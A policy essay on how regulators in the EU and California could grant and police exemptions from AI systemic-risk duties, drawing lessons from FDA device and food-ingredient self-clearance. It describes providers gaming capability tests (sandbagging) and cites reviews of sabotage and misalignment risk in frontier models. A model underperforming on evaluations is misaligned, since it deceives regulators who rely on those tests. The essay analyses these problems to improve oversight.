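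Röttger and colleagues suggest counting the users who send more than a set number of requests to a model in a period such as a month. Companies that run chatbots can do this easily. The count is less reliable when other businesses build products on a model, since a travel website with two million visitors may appear in the provider's records as one customer. Downloads and internet searches are worse measures because they reflect interest rather than use. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers with a few thousand users would not have to report under the proposal, while models that reach millions could face extra oversight.

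Evidence about how widely a model is used may be hypothetical at the time of a rebuttal. A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no users of the model yet, so it can only point to its business plan. If it releases the model's weights, it cannot count the people who run copies on their own computers. A promise to restrict access may not help, since the Commission could treat it as a safeguard rather than as evidence of limited use.

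### Comparison with a model that someone has tested

A provider can also argue that its model is weaker than one already known to be harmless, as SB 1047's comparison route would have allowed. This comparison reduces the testing needed and is one of the few kinds of evidence available before training. Its value depends on how similar the two models are and how thoroughly the other one was tested.

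Anthropic has used a version of this argument in its own risk assessments. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. In February 2026 it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", automating research with catastrophic results. These comparisons are stronger than comparisons between different companies' models, because a single developer probably uses similar data and methods for all its models and can run the same tests on each.

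But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. If the case for Opus 4.6 was inadequate, so was the case for every weaker model that depended on it. A regulator that accepts comparisons should therefore demand more evidence for the strongest model than it would for a single exemption, since a mistake about that model would also affect every model compared with it.

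The comparison should also cover the dangerous skill itself. If the bank wants to show that its model is no better at hacking than an older, well-tested model, it should run the same hacking tests on both, with equal effort. Few models outside the leading laboratories have been tested thoroughly enough by experts to serve as the reference.

### When an outsider accepts that risk is low

Evidence that a model's capabilities are limited can support a judgment that its risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards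 or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reasoning resembles the Commission's because it relies on what a model cannot do and gives little weight to safeguards. But Anthropic could not have used it for the EU's capability argument, because Anthropic's models are among the most advanced. Anthropic would need the no-risk argument, and the review covered only one of the risks that argument must address. For example, a model might be too limited to escape human control but still able to help a criminal.

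A best guess that a model is not dangerous would probably not be enough. If the EU courts require arguments with a "high degree of plausibility", a provider would struggle to meet that standard by citing an outside reviewer who agrees with its conclusion but finds the supporting report inadequate. Under SB 1047's April draft, a developer would have found it just as hard to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger on this evidence.

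The reviewers also had limited access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. In September, METR had also relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. The Commission has stronger powers to demand access, but unless it uses them, it too will judge a company's model largely on the company's evidence.

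A finding that depends on limited capability can also go out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A leading laboratory's exemption on these grounds should cover only tested models and lapse when the laboratory trains a stronger one. A weak model like the telecoms company's could keep its exemption longer, but the Commission should still have it retested when better elicitation methods appear.

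## Do exemptions invite strategic claims?

A company that seeks an exemption usually runs the tests itself and chooses which results to submit. It may therefore claim an exemption that it doubts its model deserves, or choose evidence that makes a weak claim look stronger. There is no public record of how often AI developers do this, because the European Commission has published no decision on a rebuttal and SB 1047 never became law. The evidence comes instead from the incentives each law creates and from two older American systems, for medical devices and food ingredients, that let companies avoid a full safety review.

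### When a claim is worth making

A developer gains most from a claim when the duties are expensive and the checks are weak. Suppose the duties on one model cost €5 million and a claim costs €500,000 to prepare. If success saved the whole €5 million, the claim would be worth making at any chance of success above 10%. Even a poor claim might have that chance where officials rarely check.

If filing a claim suspended the duties for six months, a company could profit from the delay even if it expected to lose. In the EU, filing does not suspend the duties, so the company keeps paying to comply while it waits for the Commission's decision. If it has spent €3 million by then, success saves only the remaining €2 million, and the claim needs at least a 25% chance of success to be worth its cost.

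A claim can also embarrass the company that makes it. Under the EU's capability argument, a provider has to tell the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced, which is awkward for a start-up that tells investors the opposite, but the start-up risks little if the filing stays confidential. SB 1047's exemption depended on a model's dangers rather than its rank, so a developer could have claimed it without embarrassment and even mentioned it in advertising.

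Some developers would also worry that claiming an exemption could expose their secrets. The European Commission wants details of a model's design and training data. Officials must protect business secrets, but a laboratory whose main advantage is its data might still prefer to accept the duties. In California, a developer that claimed an exemption before training had to give only the basis for its decision.

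### The EU and California compared

SB 1047 would probably have invited more doubtful claims than the EU procedure does, because an exemption would have taken effect without any official's agreement and immediately ended most duties. A developer that claimed one before training would never have had to test the finished model, so it could have saved money from the start by underestimating how capable the model would be. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports and advised the attorney general on possible violations. But exempt developers would not have had to file these reports, so the Division would have had little information besides the original certificate.

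The threat of prosecution for perjury would have discouraged developers from lying more than from being too optimistic. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that an honest mistake is not perjury. An executive who had not looked hard for a dangerous ability could have honestly sworn that they found none. The attorney general could still have sued over a wrong claim based on careless testing, but only after someone noticed the error.

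These deterrents might also have discouraged the wrong companies. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the certainty the bill demanded "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". A cautious company with a harmless model might therefore have complied in full, while a more confident company with worse evidence claimed the exemption.

The EU procedure may attract many weak filings too. A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission anyway and can attach forecasts it has already made for its own use, so adding arguments may cost far less than €500,000. A rejection leaves it no worse off than not filing them. But a weak filing has no effect unless officials accept it, so strategic claims in the EU would mainly waste the AI Office's time. In California, they could have left dangerous models without required safeguards.

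The EU is most exposed to strategic claims when providers submit forecasts made before training. Suppose a provider's honest forecasts of its model's score run from 0.7 to 1.2, and a score of 0.99 counts as high-impact. If the provider submits only a forecast of 0.8, every number in the filing may be defensible, and the Commission has no model to test. Asking for the full range and the results of the smaller trial models would make this selective reporting harder.

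### A few points on one test

Small changes in a benchmark result matter when a model is close to the cutoff. The publisher's hypothetical model scored 1.10 on the scale that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, just above the cutoff of 0.99, which is GPT-4o's score. The formula multiplies the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, so a four-point drop in that result, from 45% to 41%, would lower the score by 0.13, to about 0.97. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so about eight more wrong answers would move the model below the cutoff.

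Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between a developer that makes its model less competent on the relevant tests and one that does too little to bring out what the model can do. A developer that makes its model weaker at everything deceives nobody, and the public may be safer. The legal problem arises when a model is weaker only in the tests and its users get something stronger.

An official could not tell from the score alone whether the publisher had cheated, because a drop of 0.13 is about the size of the score's random error. Treating scores within 0.25 of the line as inconclusive would help. The publisher's model would then have to score below 0.74 to qualify, which would take a drop of about 11 points on GPQA-diamond. Officials would be more likely to notice a gap that large, particularly if the publisher advertised better results. The bank's model, at 0.67, would still qualify.

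### How gaming changes the error rate

The effect of strategic testing on exemptions depends on how many dangerous models become exempt because of it. In a hypothetical example, 400 models are above a compute threshold, 100 of them (25%) are dangerous, and every provider applies for an exemption. The test clears 90% of the harmless models and 10% of the dangerous ones, so 270 harmless and 10 dangerous models become exempt. About 3.6% of the exempt models are then dangerous. If strategic testing allows half of the dangerous models to become exempt, that share rises to about 16%.

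| Invented case | Harmless models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Dangerous share of cleared models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testing | 270 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Strategic testing | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| Strategic testing, and half the harmless models' providers do not apply | 135 | 50 | 27% |

Whether providers test honestly or strategically could change which models a regulator should exempt. If the duties cost €5 million per model and avert €50 million of harm when a model is dangerous, a regulator should exempt models whose chance of being dangerous is below 10%. Test results that would put a model below 10% if its provider tested honestly could leave it above 10% if the provider tested strategically.

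The last row shows that who applies also matters. If claims are expensive or embarrassing, some providers of harmless models will not make them. Dangerous models then make up a larger share of those that pass the test, even though the test is no less accurate than before.

The 16% figure assumes a high rate of successful cheating, with 40 of the 90 dangerous models that would otherwise fail managing to pass. If only nine of the 90 passed this way, the share would be about 6.6%. Nobody has measured the real rate for AI models.

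### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell most medical devices without the clinical trials required for premarket approval, its stricter route. Under the easier route, 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (a "predicate"). This is much like SB 1047's comparison route.

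The FDA evaluated 13,199 submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices this way from 2003 to 2007 and cleared 90% of them, according to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. The FDA also cleared 228 of 342 submissions for devices in the highest risk class. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the FDA should either move those devices to a lower class or require premarket approval. A regulator can therefore knowingly let products use an easy route that suits them badly.

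Comparison can also pass a fault from one device to the next. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) relied on a predicate that had its own Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

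One old product can be the basis for many new ones. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, including one from before 1976 with 183. The FDA's public database had no summary of the evidence for six of the 11. Three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and included no clinical data. The other two were too old for the database to hold evidence on them.

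Small differences between each device and its predicate can also add up along a chain of predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links this to failures of surgical meshes and metal-on-metal hip implants.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This does not show that the easier route is safer, because devices with premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with. Counts of recalls by route also prove little, because nearly all devices use 510(k). That route accounted for 97% of the recalled devices in this study and, according to the systematic review, 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009.

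Serious recalls are also rare. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 6.2% of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k) had a recall and 0.3% had a Class I recall. A critic of the 2023 study told RAPS (2023), an association of regulatory professionals that publishes news, that a recall can result from a later change to a product or from unforeseen events. This is a good reason not to blame every recall on the predicate, but it does not explain why devices with recalled predicates did so much worse than the matched ones.

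None of these studies measured whether makers chose bad predicates on purpose. They are better evidence that a mistake can spread through a system of comparisons even if nobody is gaming it.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. An FDA reviewer examines each 510(k) submission, whereas SB 1047 did not require anyone to approve a comparison, so the AI version was more exposed to abuse. But a device only has to be similar to its predicate, while the April draft required the new model to be weaker than the one it was compared with. A chain of such comparisons could therefore lead to stronger models only if measurement was imperfect. If each of five successive models were 0.1 points stronger than the one before it and nobody noticed, the last would be 0.5 points stronger than the original.

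Recalls are also a poor guide to how people would discover a mistake about AI. Doctors and patients report devices that fail, but a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone misuses it. Nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded, as a maker can with a faulty device.

### Food ingredients that companies clear themselves

SB 1047's self-declared exemption more closely resembled one in American food law. Since 1958, ingredients that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) have not needed the FDA's approval before sale. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, members of Congress had salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind. In 1997 the FDA, short of staff and money, proposed that companies notify it voluntarily, according to *Secret Ingredients*. A company can now decide for itself that an ingredient, even a new one, is GRAS and sell it without telling the agency.

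Companies have used this freedom widely. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) cites an estimate that they have cleared at least 1,000 substances without notifying the FDA. The paper also examines 403 notices that companies did submit between 2015 and 2020. In 30% of them, the company relied on its own employee's opinion that the ingredient was safe, and in another 13%, on the opinion of an employee of a firm it had hired. The rest used expert panels, but seven people held 46% of the 732 panel seats. In 2017, the FDA published draft advice on avoiding conflicts of interest, but none of the panels from the next three years followed it.

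This is strong evidence that companies choose friendly reviewers when the law lets them. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Matouskova and colleagues counted conflicts of interest and did not test whether the ingredients were unsafe. One of the researchers worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which has pressed for tighter rules. The sample may also understate the industry's conflicts of interest, since it includes only companies that chose to notify the FDA.

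Companies can also game the system by asking the FDA to stop evaluating a notice if the agency's questions go badly. The request has no regulatory consequence, and the company can go on selling the ingredient. Of the 1,215 notices that the FDA had resolved, 231 (19%) ended with a letter saying the agency had stopped evaluating them, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Some companies may have had innocent reasons to withdraw, such as a change of plans.

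The European Commission's guidelines do not cover cases where a provider withdraws its arguments after seeing a draft rejection. The provider would gain less from withdrawing than a food company does, because its systemic-risk duties would continue, but it would avoid having a reasoned rejection on record. The Commission could address this by recording why the provider withdrew and considering the draft rejection if the provider tried again.

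The FDA's proposed rule from August, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), would make notices compulsory and is open for comment until 9 December. Companies could still sell an ingredient before and during the agency's review (Henderson, 2026, *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*). The FDA admits it does not know how many ingredients companies have cleared on their own.

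Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, object that companies with good evidence will file and those with the worst evidence will not. A company that does not file only becomes a higher priority for later review, and the FDA must find it first. Harrison and Smith are lawyers who advise the food industry, but Henderson quotes the advocacy group Consumer Reports making much the same complaint about enforcement. Tightening such a system late is also legally difficult. The FDA conceded in 2016 that it lacked express authority to require notices, and AGG (2026), in *Self-GRAS No More?*, expects significant legal challenges.

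SB 1047's exemption was stricter than the food system in one important way. A developer had to send the state a certificate under penalty of perjury, so officials would at least have known which models were exempt. Few certificates would have come in at first, because hardly anyone could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a small office could have read them all. But reading them would not have been enough to verify the claims, because AI evaluators have not had the decades that toxicologists have had to develop their tests. The food system is a better guide to what happens when nobody checks exemption claims than to how many AI developers would cheat.

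### Checking the tests

The most useful safeguard is for the regulator to rerun the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's results take precedence if they are substantially better than the provider's and were obtained with the methods the provider claims to have used. The regulator does not have to prove that anyone cheated, which would be almost impossible for a difference of a few points.

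In the invented example, rerunning every test well enough to undo the strategic testing would cut the dangerous share from 16% back to 3.6%. Rerunning a random quarter of the tests would catch only 10 of the 40 models that had passed because of strategic testing, and the share would fall to about 13%. Random checks would lower it further if the prospect of being checked deterred companies from cheating.

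Repeating a provider's own method exposes a false report but not a poor method, so the regulator also needs the freedom to try a better one. Reruns are impossible before training, because there is no model to test. The regulator also needs enough staff to do them. According to Harrison and Smith, when the FDA began requiring notices of certain health claims on supplements, it received so many that it started just filing them and rarely reviewed them.

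A fixed test procedure gives the provider less freedom to choose among results. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the style of prompt, the model's settings and the number of runs. They use one run for MMLU-Pro and the average of three for each of the other question-and-answer tests. They acknowledge that this works less well for long tasks in which a model uses tools, because the result depends more on the tester's effort. They also suggest that the regulator keep some test questions hidden. If a model did much better on those than on equally hard public ones, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

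Under a fixed procedure, if a model kept running out of its allotted text, as DeepSeek-R1 did, its provider could truthfully submit the poor score and say it had followed the official procedure. The regulator should be able to correct such a result.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect providers' concern for their reputations to restrain them, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a bad model. That is plausible for a company that sells its model on performance. But this concern would not restrain the bank if only its own staff used its model, or any company whose low scores stayed confidential. Regulators could strengthen the restraint by requiring providers to submit every result they have advertised or shown to investors.

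### Penalties and continuing duties

A fine deters cheating only if its expected cost is greater than the gain. If a false claim saves €5 million and has a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed €50 million. Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €3 billion could face a fine of up to €90 million. A small company could face a fine of €15 million, an expected cost of only €1.5 million, so the chance of discovery would have to be above one in three to deter it. Better checking would therefore deter small companies more than the threat of fines would, though a €15 million fine might ruin some of them, and their managers would probably take that into account.

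The European Commission can fine a provider for failing to notify, but it is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for volunteering misleading arguments. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as the Commission's formal requests for information, so a provider might argue that the clause does not cover arguments it volunteered. The Commission could avoid that dispute by putting its main questions in a formal request.

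In SB 53, California's lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly's analysis. If a false statement has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 per violation. The good-faith exception is fair, because an honest company can easily be wrong about what its model can do. The reasonableness requirement should stop companies from using the exception to excuse careless testing, if courts are willing to examine the tests.

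Keeping the duties in force during a review removes the reward for delay without requiring officials to detect anything. The burden falls on providers whose claims turn out to be right. A compromise would suspend the paperwork, which a provider can complete later, but keep the requirements to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft, which cannot be undone.

### Keeping exemptions up to date

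The EU's renotification rule depends on the provider to report facts that could end its own exemption. A provider that stops testing may never learn those facts. The rule would work better if it required new tests at a fixed point, such as the end of training.

An expiry date would work even if the provider admitted nothing. If an exemption lapsed after a year unless the provider submitted new results, testers could use methods that did not exist the first time. An honest provider making the EU's capability argument should usually pass again, because its model will have fallen further behind the most advanced models. A longer period would make sense for a model far below the line, since annual tests would add expense and reveal little.

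If the EU published its exemption decisions, other people could check them for mistakes. Competitors have a commercial reason to check, and researchers could try to get higher scores from a model than its provider reported. Matouskova and colleagues could count the seats on food panels only because the FDA publishes the notices it receives. The EU could publish each exempt model's name, the ground for the exemption and the main scores without revealing how the provider built the model. Publication would embarrass some honest providers, and a few might decide not to claim. The Commission could make this less likely by leaving out the names of providers whose claims it rejected.

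Employees are often the only people who know that a company tested badly on purpose, and Hobbhahn and colleagues list whistleblower reports as one way to discover it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But according to the California Assembly's analysis, lawmakers dropped contractors from its protection, and outside specialists may well do some of the most revealing tests. Whistleblowers also find it easier to report a false number than a lack of effort. Rules on how much effort testers must make would give whistleblowers something definite to report.

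### The cost to small developers

Small developers can fairly object that these safeguards together would make an exemption useless to them. Suppose a small provider's duties cost €1 million, a well-documented claim costs €500,000 and the chance of success is 60%. By the time of the decision, the provider has already spent €400,000 on the duties. Success would save the other €600,000, so the claim is worth 0.6 × €600,000, or €360,000. That is less than the claim costs, so the provider would not file even if its model were harmless. A large provider with duties of €20 million, 40% of it already spent, would expect to save €7.2 million and would file.

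The exemption would then go mainly to the companies that could most easily have afforded to comply with the duties. It might also become less reliable, since many providers with harmless models would not apply, as in the last row of the table.

Matching the scrutiny to how close a model is to the line would be better than weakening safeguards for everyone, because a small company can train a dangerous model too. If the telecoms company's model scores 55% on MMLU-Pro, the company could submit that result with samples of the model's answers, and the regulator could cheaply repeat the test. The publisher's model, just above the line, would need the full set of tests.

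Harrison and Smith propose a similar split for food. Every company would enter its ingredients in a basic registry, and those that volunteered a full notice would get some legal protection. They cite the FDA's estimate that a full notice takes 180 hours to prepare. At €150 an hour that is €27,000, which even a small AI developer could pay to contest its classification. But such a cheap test needs a finished model, so a provider that had to file before training would need the right to submit its results later.
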